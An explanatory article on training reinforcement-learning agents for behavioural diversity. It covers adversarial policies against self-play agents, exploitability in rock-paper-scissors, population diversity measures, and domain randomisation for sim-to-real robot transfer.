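# Training agents for behavioural diversity to make them robust to failure and exploitation

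## Why a trained agent settles on one behaviour and how that fails

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error from rewards. Ordinary training tends to produce an agent with a single way of doing its task. It may score very well in training but fail when its surroundings change or when an opponent learns its weaknesses. Training for behavioural diversity is a group of methods that try to prevent this by varying either the situations in which the agent trains or the agent's own behaviour.

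### Why one behaviour is enough for the reward

At each step of a reinforcement-learning task, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called a policy, which is usually a neural network. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) defines a policy as a mapping from states to actions. A policy can be deterministic, always giving the same action in the same state, or stochastic, giving each action a probability and drawing one according to those probabilities.

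Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward,

E[*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …],

where *r*₀, *r*₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over chance, and the discount factor *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

If the agent can see the full state, some deterministic policy always achieves the highest possible total reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives this result for any finite Markov decision process, the standard model of such a task, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. An action's value in a given state is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the states it leads to, assuming the best play afterwards. A policy that mixes actions earns the weighted average of their values, which can't exceed the highest of them. If one action is worth 10 and another 6,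 choosing the first 80% of the time earns 9.2 on average, while always choosing it earns 10. The same holds in every state, so a policy that always takes a best action loses no reward. RL Theory's *The Fundamental Theorem* gives the full proof and also shows that memory of earlier states cannot help.

Two actions can have exactly the same value, and according to RL Theory such ties can be extremely common. Any mixture of the tied actions is then also optimal, so neither a mixture nor a single action earns more reward. In practice, training often settles on one action anyway. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that a broad class of update rules, without KL regularisation, ends up putting all the probability on one of several equally good options, which is known as mode collapse. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*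 (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) also observes that most standard methods aim for a deterministic policy.

The theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) describes a maze in which different places give the agent the same sensor reading. A deterministic policy without memory must take the same action in all of them, so the agent circles forever without reaching the reward. In a smaller example from *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024), the agent observes nothing about which of three states it is in, and the best fixed policy takes one of its two actions with probability about 0.39. Randomness can therefore help even without an opponent, when the agent lacks information it needs to choose well.

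### Failure when conditions change

An agent often lacks this kind of information when it moves from training into use. Ghosh, Rahme and Kumar (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, show that a limited set of training conditions turns even a fully observed task into a partly observed one. The agent may see the full state of its environment but still be unable to tell from its training which of many possible environments it is in. A policy that is optimal under the training conditions is not guaranteed to do well under others. The most common case is the reality gap, the loss of performance when an agent trained in simulation is used in the physical world.

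Some trained agents fail after a small change that makes the task easier. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, built HackAtari, a collection of altered Atari video games, most of them simplified. In the original Pong, the computer-controlled paddle follows the ball up and down, so its position is a good guide to the ball's. Trained agents relied on that paddle, and their scores fell when one alteration made it stand still whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent. This change should not affect a player who watches the ball. The usual maps of what the network responds to would not have revealed this reliance, because they highlighted the ball as well as both paddles.

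Across 17 games and about thirty alterations, every algorithm that Blüml and colleagues tested lost performance. The smallest overall drop was 20%, for agents that work from a list of objects instead of raw pixels. The IMPALA algorithm still scored above the expert human level on average, so a large drop did not always mean poor play. The 128 human volunteers each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes before trying an altered version, and they adapted far better than the agents.

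Nothing in these altered games was trying to beat the agent. Changed conditions may or may not expose a weakness, and one that appears in only one in a million situations has little effect on average performance. An opponent who can learn is a separate danger, because it can look for that one situation and bring it about every time.

### Exploitation by an opponent

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this danger in *Adversarial Policies*, using two-player games between simulated humanoid robots. The victims were existing agents that a team at OpenAI had trained by self-play, meaning against copies of themselves, in this case randomly chosen older versions of the opponent. Self-play seems likely to make agents robust, since each agent always trains against an opponent trained to win.

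The attacker could only control the other robot and play against the victim as often as it liked. It could not read the victim's network or tamper with the victim's observations. The victim's policy stayed fixed throughout, as a deployed system's often would. This made the game an ordinary single-agent task, with the victim's reactions as part of the environment, so the researchers could train the adversarial policy with a standard algorithm and a reward for winning. They trained it for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% of the 680 million to 1,360 million used to train the victims. The training took around eight hours on four processor cores.

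In *You Shall Not Pass*, a runner has to get past a blocker to a finish line. The adversarial blocker never stood up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner lost its balance without any contact. This blocker won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for the normal blocker. In *Sumo Humans*, the player who falls first loses, so the adversary could not use this trick and instead learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of its games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the kneeling adversary won 62% and 45% of its games, less often than the best normal opponents. The attack worked poorly when the sumo wrestlers had simpler four-legged bodies, which may mean that an adversary needs many joints to confuse its victim.

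Gleave and colleagues tested whether any strange opponent would have done as well as the adversary. Robots that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games in *You Shall Not Pass* and in sumo, but 30% to 50% in a penalty shoot-out game, so strangeness alone explains part of the adversary's success there. The researchers also blinded the runner by replacing the opponent's position with a fixed reading. The blinded runner lost to the normal blocker in 78% of games but beat the adversary in 99%, which shows that the adversary had been winning through what the runner saw.

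Retraining the runner against the adversary cut that adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. When the researchers repeated the attack on the retrained runner, they found a new adversary that won at least as often, this time by lying where the runner would trip. Gleave's account of the humanoid work, *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (2020), contrasts the victims' strong average performance with their extremely poor worst case. It also compares the results to rock-paper-scissors, because no policy was best overall and which one won depended on the opponent. Related attacks have since beaten very strong Go programs.

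### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work out in full. The winner gains 1, the loser loses 1, and a tie scores 0. If a policy plays rock with probability *r*, paper with probability *p* and scissors with probability *s*, an opponent who always plays paper gains *r* − *s* per game on average, because paper beats rock and loses to scissors. Always playing rock gains *s* − *p*, and always playing scissors gains *p* − *r*. The option with the largest gain is the best response, the policy that does best against a given, fixed opponent. The opponent does not need to mix moves, by the same averaging argument as before.

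| Policy (rock / paper / scissors) | Opponent's gain from rock | From paper | From scissors | Loss to a best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| 50 / 25 / 25 | 0 | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 33⅓ / 33⅓ / 33⅓ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the opponent to gain nothing, we need *r* ≤ *s*, *s* ≤ *p* and *p* ≤ *r*, so all three must be equal. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing policy alone. Two players who both use the even mix are therefore in a Nash equilibrium, the only one in this game.

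Exploitability is how much more a best-responding opponent gains against a policy than it would get at equilibrium. Equilibrium play here is worth 0 to both sides, so the last column of the table gives the exploitability of each policy: 1, 0.25 and 0. Murphy defines exploitability for a pair of policies, as the average of what each player's best response would win, which gives the same figures when both players use the same policy. In larger games, the exact best response is usually too hard to compute, but training an adversary, as Gleave and colleagues did, gives a lower bound on the victim's exploitability.

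The theorem that a deterministic policy is always good enough applies to an environment whose rules stay fixed. Against someone who always plays rock, always playing paper is optimal, and mixing in other moves only lowers the average payoff. But an opponent who is free to change moves can exploit constant paper by switching to scissors. Self-play can cycle endlessly from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, list such cycles among the reasons why it may never reach an equilibrium.

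However, the even mix only breaks even on average against a player who always throws rock, whom paper would beat every time. Randomness also does not protect a player unless the probabilities suit the game. The 50/25/25 policy uses all three moves and still loses. In some games, the right mixture is a single action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other, the only equilibrium is for both to betray with certainty.

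### Varied experience and varied behaviour

Variety can be in what an agent encounters during training, such as different environments or opponents, or in what the agent does. Behaviour can vary within one policy, such as the even mix of rock, paper and scissors, or across several policies that each always do the same thing. For example, three players who always throw rock, paper and scissors respectively are as hard to exploit as the even mix if one is picked at random for each game. If the same player stays for a hundred games, the opponent will soon learn which throw beats it.

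Training against varied opponents does not necessarily make an agent's own behaviour varied. Suppose an agent plays rock-paper-scissors against equal numbers of opponents who always throw rock, always throw paper or always throw scissors, and it cannot tell them apart. Every policy averages exactly 0 against this group, so the reward does not favour mixing over always throwing rock. The agent may therefore still have an exploitability of 1 after training against every move in the game.

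An agent also settles on one behaviour when the reward varies. Suppose 60% of users want answer A and 40% want answer B, and the agent cannot see which kind of user is asking. Always giving A satisfies 60% of users, while giving A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time satisfies only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Training on many reward functions at once still maximises their average, and GX-Chen and colleagues report that standard training of this kind often collapses to average, unspecialised behaviour.

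A designer may want an agent that settles on one behaviour. A walking robot doesn't need a second gait if its first works on ice, gravel and carpet. Czempin and Gleave trained a single agent against a population of opponents because they conjectured that earlier defences had failed by exposing the victim to too little variety among its adversaries. They wanted one policy that was hard to beat, however it behaved. Conversely, the humanoid victims drew their actions from a probability distribution, but this variety within the policy did not protect them.

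The main training methods add variety in different places. Domain randomisation varies the environment, training one policy across many randomly drawn versions of it. Adversarial training adds opponents or disturbances that learn to make the agent fail. An entropy bonus rewards a single policy for choosing actions more randomly. KL regularisation also acts on a single policy. It penalises distance from a reference policy, often one that imitates people, and so can preserve any variety in the reference. Repertoire methods produce several policies that each solve the same task in a different way. Population methods train or keep a set of policies as one another's opponents or partners, so each member encounters whatever variety there is in the others' behaviour.

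## How behavioural diversity is measured

To train for behavioural diversity, or to say that one population is more varied than another, researchers need a number. For a single policy the usual choice is entropy, which measures how random its choice of action is:

*H* = −Σ *π*(*a*|*s*) log *π*(*a*|*s*),

where *π*(*a*|*s*) is the probability of action *a* in state *s*, and the sum runs over the actions. In rock-paper-scissors, always throwing rock has an entropy of 0, while the even mix has the highest possible entropy, log 3 or about 1.10. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists entropy among the most fundamental measures of diversity in deep reinforcement learning, but warns that extra randomness often fails to improve a policy and can make learning much less efficient.

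Entropy also describes only one policy at a time. If one player always throws rock, another always throws paper and a third always throws scissors, each has an entropy of 0, although together they use all three moves. Measures for sets of policies compare the policies with one another, either by what they do or by the results they get.

### Distance between action distributions

Two policies that receive the same observation each return a probability distribution over actions, and the distance between these distributions shows how differently the policies behave. One option is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. It is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies that never choose the same action. Another is the KL divergence,

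KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*a*) log [*p*(*a*) / *q*(*a*)],

which is infinite if *p* ever takes an action that *q* never takes. The Wasserstein distance is the least cost of moving probability from one distribution until it matches the other, with longer moves costing more. It suits continuous actions, such as the speed of a motor, because two nearly equal speeds count as nearly the same action.

Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, use the Wasserstein distance to measure variety within teams of robots. They run the team, record what its members observe, and feed every recorded observation to both policies of each pair. The average distance over these observations is *d*(*i*, *j*), the behavioural distance between agents *i* and *j*. System Neural Diversity (SND) is the mean over all pairs in a team of *n* agents:

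SND = 2 / [*n*(*n* − 1)] × Σ *d*(*i*, *j*).

SND is an average, so it does not grow with the size of the team. Bettini and colleagues trained teams of two to eight agents on a navigation task in which each agent had its own goal, and SND stayed close to 1.5. Hierarchic Social Entropy, an older measure from robotics, rose from 1.51 to 5.21 on the same teams. It groups agents into clusters at every possible distance threshold, computes the entropy of the cluster sizes and adds up the results, so each new behaviour raises the total.

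The researchers then gave one goal to half of each team and another goal to the other half. As team size increased from two agents to eight, SND fell from 1.49 to 0.81 because many pairs of agents behaved almost identically, while Hierarchic Social Entropy rose from 1.49 to 1.91. Whether the larger team is more or less diverse depends on whether redundancy should lower a team's diversity score.

Some evidence links higher SND to robustness. In another task, two robots joined by a rod with an off-centre load had to pass through a gap. A pair with separate policies and a pair sharing one policy both reached the maximum reward, but the pair with separate policies, which had the higher SND, performed better when the researchers added noise to the observations. The experiment compared two ways of training, so SND may be a marker of the extra resilience rather than its cause.

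The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the team's size, and 100 agents make 4,950 pairs. Ray (2026) found in *Graph-SND* that a random tenth of the pairs gives nearly the same average difference in about a tenth of the time. Averaging only over neighbouring agents also saves time, but the result can be zero even if agents further apart behave differently.

None of these distances depends on what the actions lead to. In *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021) account for later states by comparing occupancy measures, which are how often each policy visits each state-action pair. One different turn at a junction then counts for more, because it changes every state that follows. Computing exact occupancy measures is infeasible in large games, so they train a neural network on familiar states and actions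 and treat large prediction errors as a sign of novelty.

### Determinants of a similarity matrix

An average over pairs of agents can hide how few distinct behaviours a population has. Under the SND formula, 100 agents split evenly between two behaviours score about half as high as 100 agents with 100 equally different behaviours.

The determinant of a similarity matrix measures the diversity of a whole set of policies at once. For two policies, the matrix has 1s on its diagonal, because each policy is perfectly similar to itself, and their similarity *k* in the other two places. Its determinant is 1 − *k*², which is 0.19 when the similarity is 0.9 and 0.99 when it is 0.1. If we draw each policy as an arrow of length 1, with similar policies pointing in similar directions, the determinant is the squared area of the parallelogram that the two arrows span. For three policies, it is the squared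 volume of the box that their arrows span.

However, adding a copy of one policy to a population of 50 very different policies reduces the determinant to 0. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues, 2021) avoids this with a measure called expected cardinality. This is the average number of policies in a random subset of the population, where each subset's probability of being drawn is proportional to the determinant of its own part of the matrix. Subsets of similar policies are rarely drawn, so a varied population tends to yield larger subsets.

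For two policies with a similarity of 0.9, the empty subset and each single policy have a determinant of 1, and the pair has 0.19. The average size is therefore (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.19) / 3.19, or about 0.75. In general,

expected cardinality = Tr(*I* − (*L* + *I*)⁻¹) = Σ *λ* / (1 + *λ*),

where *L* is the similarity matrix, *I* is the identity matrix, Tr adds up the diagonal, and the *λ*s are the eigenvalues of *L*.

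The Vendi Score also uses eigenvalues. *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues, 2026) computes it as exp(−Σ *λ* log *λ*), where the *λ* are the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix divided by the number of policies *n*. The score ranges from 1, when all the policies are identical, to *n*, when they have nothing in common, so it can be read as an effective number of behaviours.

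| Similarity of two policies | Determinant | Expected cardinality | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 1.22 |
| 1 (copies) | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |

A single policy has an expected cardinality of 0.5, and adding an exact copy raises it to 0.67, even though the copy adds no new behaviour.

Perez Nieves and colleagues measure how similar policies are by comparing their results. They build a payoff matrix *M*, with a row for each policy and a column for each opponent, and set *L* = *MM*ᵀ, so that policies with similar scores against the same opponents count as similar. The rank of *M*, the number of linearly independent rows, would be a simpler measure and is an upper limit on expected cardinality. But adding a player who throws 98% rock and 2% scissors to one who throws 99% rock and 1% scissors raises the rank by one, while expected cardinality barely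 changes.

### Coverage of behaviour descriptors

A designer can also choose a few features of behaviour that seem important and measure only those. This list of features is the behaviour descriptor. For simulated walking robots, a common descriptor is the fraction of time that each foot touches the ground. Dividing each feature's range into intervals cuts the space of possible descriptors into cells, and

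coverage = occupied cells / all cells.

Methods that keep an archive of solutions divide each behavioural feature into intervals and store the best policy found in each resulting cell. The number of cells grows quickly with the number of features. With one feature per leg and ten intervals per feature, a two-legged robot has 100 cells and a four-legged one has 10,000. The boundaries between cells are also arbitrary, so two almost identical policies count as different behaviours if a boundary falls between them. Hedayatian and colleagues measure diversity without boundaries by computing the Vendi Score from the distances between behaviour descriptors.

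A descriptor covers only the features its designer thought of. Hedayatian and colleagues trained five versions of a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to solve mathematics problems in different ways. Their descriptors recorded how much each version used Python code, explicit checking, mathematical typesetting and formatted text. The five versions had a Vendi Score of 1.85 out of a possible 5, compared with 1.04 for five versions trained independently. The researchers acknowledge that the differences were mostly in presentation, not strategy. Together, the more diverse versions solved about as many problems as the independently trained ones.

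### Response diversity

Response diversity is how differently policies score against a set of opponents. Liu and colleagues use it alongside occupancy measures, which ignore reward, because a slight difference between policies can sometimes produce a huge difference in reward, as in a maze. Against rock, paper and scissors in turn, always throwing rock scores (0, −1, 1) and always throwing paper scores (1, 0, −1). The researchers measure how far a new policy's row of scores, *a*, lies from the nearest mixture of the existing rows:

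response diversity = min ‖Σ *βᵢaᵢ* − *a*‖²,

where the weights *βᵢ* are not negative and add up to 1. A population that contains rock and paper gains nothing from a player who mixes the two evenly, because the row (½, −½, 0) is already a mixture of the others. Scissors, with the row (−1, 1, 0), adds 4.5.

A population's gamescape is the set of all mixtures of its rows. Perez Nieves and colleagues proved that adding a policy trained with their measure always enlarges the gamescape, and gave this as a reason to expect better play.

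A related measure, effective diversity, counts only the wins among policies that the population's own equilibrium uses. A population can be as varied as possible among its own members and still lose to a policy outside it. Perez Nieves and colleagues give the example of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move that beats each of the others by 0.4. Starting from rock, training based on effective diversity finds paper and scissors and then stops. It misses the fourth move because the best reply to each of the three is another of the three, which wins by a full point. The fourth move would beat every mixture of them by 0.4 per game.

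### More diversity without less exploitability

Diversity measures are often used in policy-space response oracles, an algorithm that grows a population by repeatedly adding a policy trained against a mixture of its opponents. The survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024) lists adding such a measure to the training objective as one of the main ways to vary the algorithm. Researchers hope that a more diverse population will come closer to a Nash equilibrium.

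Liu and colleagues tested their two measures separately in a game where players choose points on a plane and strategies beat each other in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. The final exploitability was 0.13 with neither measure, 0.14 with response diversity alone, and 0.41 with occupancy-based diversity alone.

Exploitability may be a poor way to judge a population, though. Suppose one player can play rock, paper or scissors, and the other can play only rock. In the equilibrium of this restricted game, the first player always plays paper, which scissors would beat every time, even though that player's population could also play an even mix of all three, which no opponent can beat on average. When Liu and colleagues instead scored each population by its best possible mixture, the one trained for occupancy-based diversity was almost as good as the others.

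Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, judge populations in a similar way. Their population exploitability is the lowest exploitability that any mixture of the members can achieve against opponents from the full game. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, write it compactly as

PE(*Π*) = min *ε*(*σ*),

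where *ε* is exploitability and the minimum is over all mixtures *σ* of the population *Π*. A population of rock and paper has a population exploitability of ⅓. Its best mixture is one third rock and two thirds paper, against which paper and scissors each gain ⅓.

Yao and colleagues proved that enlarging the gamescape is neither sufficient nor necessary for lowering population exploitability. Their counterexample gives one player stronger versions of rock, paper and scissors. Each strong move also beats its ordinary version, so strong rock beats both rock and scissors. The player's population consists of scissors, strong rock and strong paper, and the opponent's consists of rock, paper and an even mix of those two. The player can add either strong scissors or an even mix of rock and strong rock.

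Strong scissors scores better than ordinary scissors only against scissors, which nobody in this opponent population plays. The two moves therefore score the same against the population, and adding strong scissors does not enlarge the gamescape. The mix of rock and strong rock does enlarge it, because its row of scores is new. But in the full game, strong scissors lets the player mix the three strong moves evenly, which raises the average score the player can guarantee from ⅕ to ⅓. Adding the rock mix leaves the guarantee at ⅕, because strong rock already does at least as well as the mix against every move.

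Yao and colleagues therefore measure diversity in the space of policies, where it does not depend on payoffs. The policy hull of a population is the set of all policies that result from mixing its members. Their policy-space diversity is the distance from a new policy *π* to the nearest policy *π′* in the hull,

min E[KL(*π*(*s*) ‖ *π′*(*s*))],

where E averages over the states *s* that *π* visits against a chosen opponent. It is zero for a policy inside the hull and positive for one outside.

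A population whose hull contains another's has the same or lower population exploitability, and a population's exploitability is zero exactly when its hull contains an equilibrium. Yao and colleagues also showed that when training with their full objective can no longer enlarge the hull, the population has reached an equilibrium. The result they rely on shows only that each earlier enlargement cannot raise population exploitability, although they describe each one as reducing it.

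The gap is clear when rock-paper-scissors has a useless fourth move, which loses to each of the others and ties with itself. The table gives the expected cardinality of several populations, calculated from their scores against all four moves.

| Population | Expected cardinality | Population exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Rock, paper | 1.5 | ⅓ |
| Rock, paper, losing move | 2.25 | ⅓ |
| Rock, paper, scissors | 2.25 | 0 |
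| All four | 3 | 0 |

Adding scissors to a population of rock and paper makes the population impossible to exploit. Adding the losing move raises diversity by exactly as much but gives no protection against exploitation, because any mixture that uses it does worse. Response diversity is 4.5 for both additions. Policy-space diversity does not distinguish them either, because the hull of rock and paper contains neither move and the KL divergence is infinite for both.

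The reward has to separate scissors from the losing move. Yao and colleagues add their diversity term to the new policy's expected score against the opponent's current equilibrium. If the opponent also has only rock and paper, that equilibrium is always to throw paper, so scissors scores +1 and the losing move scores −1.

In their experiments, this combination beat three other versions of the algorithm in an average of 62% of games at Goofspiel, a bidding game with cards. Zhang and colleagues later tested it on a larger version of Goofspiel, with four different rules for choosing the mixture of opponents to train against. After 19.2 million steps, adding policy-space diversity had increased population exploitability under all four rules. By 153.6 million steps, it had lowered exploitability under three of them, at best from 0.230 to 0.149, but one of the three reductions was within the variation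 between runs. Choosing new policies directly by their estimated effect on population exploitability reached 0.046 with the same amount of play.

### Choices that change the ranking

All of these measures depend on what researchers choose to compare, and a different choice can reverse which population looks more diverse. Hedayatian and colleagues found this with Ant, a simulated four-legged robot whose behaviour they described by how often each foot touched the ground. When they counted every policy, the archives from two established methods, DCRL-ME and PPGA, had far higher Vendi Scores than the population from their own method, RePPO. But many of the archived policies had the robot stand almost still, with different policies raising different legs.

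After seeing this, the researchers discarded every policy that scored less than 25% of the best policy's score. PPGA's Vendi Score fell to 1.16, below RePPO's 1.82. DCRL-ME still had the highest Vendi Score, 2.69, but RePPO came first when they multiplied diversity by average performance. A descriptor based on walking speed would have grouped the motionless robots together.

The choice of distance can matter just as much. Suppose two policies choose a motor speed from normal distributions whose means are 1 apart, each with a standard deviation of 1. Their KL divergence is 0.5 and their Wasserstein distance is 1. A second pair has means only 0.1 apart but standard deviations of 0.01, which gives a KL divergence of 50 and a Wasserstein distance of 0.1. The two measures therefore rank the pairs in opposite order. KL divergence grows without limit as policies become nearly deterministic, which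 is one reason Bettini and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance.

Researchers must also choose the states in which to compare policies. If two policies differ in only 1% of the sampled states, the average distance between them will be small, however important those states are. Bettini and colleagues use states that the team visits, because a policy's behaviour in states it never encountered during training may be meaningless. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also compares policies on the states they reach, on the grounds that a fixed external set of states does not directly measure how behaviour varies in use.

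Measuring diversity only on states from ordinary play leaves out situations that only an adversary would create. In experiments by Gleave and colleagues, a humanoid runner lost its balance when its opponent lay contorted on the ground. Two runners could count as diverse because they moved quite differently in every recorded game, yet both fall over when facing that opponent.

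## Domain randomisation and varied training environments

The most direct way to prepare an agent for unfamiliar situations is to vary its environment during training. Domain randomisation does this with random versions of a simulator, in the hope that the real world will resemble some of them. Each version has its own list of settings *ξ*, such as the robot's mass and the friction of the floor. If *J*(*π*; *ξ*) is the expected total reward of policy *π* under those settings, training looks for the policy that maximises

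E[*J*(*π*; *ξ*)],

where E averages over a distribution of settings that the designer chooses. *Physical AI* (2026) gives this objective and treats the choice of distribution as part of designing the training data.

### One round of training

The designer sets a range for each property that is uncertain or likely to change. *MuJoCo-Drones-Gym* (2026), which presents a simulator for small drones, recommends ranges for the Crazyflie quadcopter. Its mass varies between 0.8 and 1.2 times the standard value, its thrust between 0.85 and 1.15 times and its drag between 0.7 and 1.3 times, with wind of up to 1 metre per second. At the start of each episode, the program draws new values from these ranges and keeps them fixed until the episode ends. The policy flies the drone under those settings while the program records its observations, actions and rewards. After each batch of flights, the learning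 algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the average reward.

The mass stays fixed within an episode because a real drone's mass does not change in mid-flight. *Physical AI* recommends resampling each parameter as often as it varies in reality, and sampling related parameters together. For example, a floor's appearance helps predict how slippery it is, but the policy learns to ignore appearance if the simulator samples it independently of friction. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) likewise warns that implausible combinations of parameters can teach a policy to disregard differences that matter.

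The policy usually does not receive the randomly drawn settings as input, so it has to learn actions that work across the whole range or, if it has a memory, infer the settings from how the robot responds.

*GzDRL* (2026) reports a small test of the method, in which a simulated quadcopter had to balance an upright pole. The researchers trained one policy with fixed settings and another with mass, inertia and motor response times that changed by up to 10% every ten episodes. The second policy's reward was slightly lower during training, at 398 compared with 428. Over 1,000 test episodes with randomised settings, its average reward was 643, compared with 440 for the first. Because the test took place in simulation, it shows robustness to the kinds of change used in training, but not to all the conditions a real drone would face.

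### From random textures to physical robots

Domain randomisation predates deep learning. *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) recounts that in 1997 Jakobi proposed completely randomising all aspects of a simulator that have no basis in reality and slightly randomising those that do.

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, applied domain randomisation to images. They trained a network to locate objects using only simulated pictures with random, deliberately unrealistic textures. They reasoned that, with enough variety, the network might treat the real world as just another variation. The network located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres, accurately enough for a robot to grasp them. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (2026) credits Peng and colleagues with popularising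 the same approach for dynamics, meaning how a robot and its surroundings move.

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) reports how much randomising the training images helped a network judge the position of a Rubik's cube from camera images. Without randomisation, the network's average error in the cube's orientation was 4° in simulation and 129° in reality. With randomisation, the error rose to 6.5° in simulation but fell to 7.8° in reality.

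### How wide to make the ranges

Wider randomisation ranges are more likely to include the real robot, but a policy that must cope with very different conditions may become cautious in all of them. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares three range widths for a walking humanoid. The error in its forward speed was 0.345 metres per second with narrow ranges, 0.201 with intermediate ones and 0.265 with wide ones. The errors in sideways movement and turning hardly changed.

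*Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) found no clear benefit from randomising actuator gains, which set how strongly the motors respond to commands. Starting the bicycle at random velocities helped much more, because the agent then discovered stable forward motion almost immediately.

Randomisation also cannot make up for a simulator that leaves out something important. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes a four-legged robot for which randomised dynamics alone were not enough. The researchers first had to improve the simulator's model of the motors, and then randomised only what remained uncertain. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends the same order for tasks that need precision.

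The two approaches can be combined. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies the camera's position only slightly around its measured location, but varies appearance far more, with 920 lighting conditions and 957 textures. Other methods use data from the real robot to set the randomisation ranges. SimOpt, for instance, adjusts the distribution until simulated movements match real ones.

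### Ranges that widen automatically

Akkaya and colleagues had previously tuned their randomisation ranges by hand, which took months of repeated testing on the robot. They replaced this with automatic domain randomisation, which begins with a single simulated environment based on measurements of the real hand. In some episodes, the algorithm sets one randomly chosen parameter to the edge of its current range and samples the others from their ranges. Once it has enough results for that edge, it widens the range there by a fixed step if the average result reaches an upper threshold, and narrows it if the average is at or below a lower one.

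The team tested the method on a simpler task, in which the hand had to turn a block to one target orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 targets.

| Training | Average successes in simulation | Average successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Manual ranges, 14 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, 14 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic ranges, longest run | 46.7 | 32.0 |

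The simulated tests used the manual ranges, which favoured the policy trained on them. That policy did slightly better in simulation than the one trained on automatic ranges, but much worse on the real hand. However, each real result comes from only ten trials, and the team had tuned the manual ranges for an earlier version of the hand. An older policy trained with those ranges had once averaged 18.8 successes, but averaged only 4.0 on the new set-up.

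Manipulating the Rubik's cube was much harder. A standard program worked out the moves, and the hand had to carry them out. The best policy, which trained for months, completed half of a full scramble in 60% of trials and all of it in 20%. These results used sensors inside the cube as well as cameras. With cameras alone, the hand never completed a full scramble.

Widening the randomisation ranges gradually helped in itself. The researchers trained new policies from scratch on fixed ranges copied from different stages of the automatic run. All of these policies learned more slowly than the one whose ranges grew, and those with the widest ranges learned slowest.

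Training in varied environments also produced a single policy that adjusts its behaviour to the conditions it meets. The policy had a memory, and seems to have used it to identify the environment it was in. In simulation, its first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds each. When the researchers erased its memory partway through, the next flips slowed down again. A separate network could predict from the memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, with over 80% accuracy.

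### When a good average hides a failure

Maximising the average can still produce a policy that fails completely in some environments. Suppose a robot is equally likely to walk on a rough or a slippery floor. Policy A scores 100 on the rough floor and 0 on the slippery one, while policy B scores 45 on both. Domain randomisation favours A because its average is 50 compared with B's 45, even though B is better in the worst case. B would have the higher average if slippery floors made up more than 55% of the draws, so the choice depends on frequencies that the designer may have guessed.

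*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) trains a policy on the environments where it does worst. The objective is the conditional value at risk, which is the average return over the worst fraction *ε* of environments. When *ε* is 1, this is the ordinary average, and as *ε* shrinks, it approaches the worst-case return. In the example with two floors, setting *ε* to 0.5 gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 45.

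In each round, the algorithm draws 240 versions of the robot, runs the policy once on each, and updates it using only the worst fraction *ε* of the runs. Using only the worst runs from the start made learning unstable, because a new policy also needs successful runs to learn from. The researchers therefore used every run for the first 100 rounds and only the worst ones for the next 100.

They tested the method on a simulated one-legged hopping robot, varying its torso mass, joint damping and inertia, and the ground friction. The table gives the average return across many combinations of these settings and the 10th percentile, which the worst tenth of results fall below.

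| Training | Average return | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| One robot with average settings | 1,710 | 414 |
| Varied robots, all runs | 3,224 | 1,354 |
| Varied robots, worst 10% of runs | 3,063 | 2,848 |
| Varied robots, worst 5% of runs | 2,889 | 2,633 |

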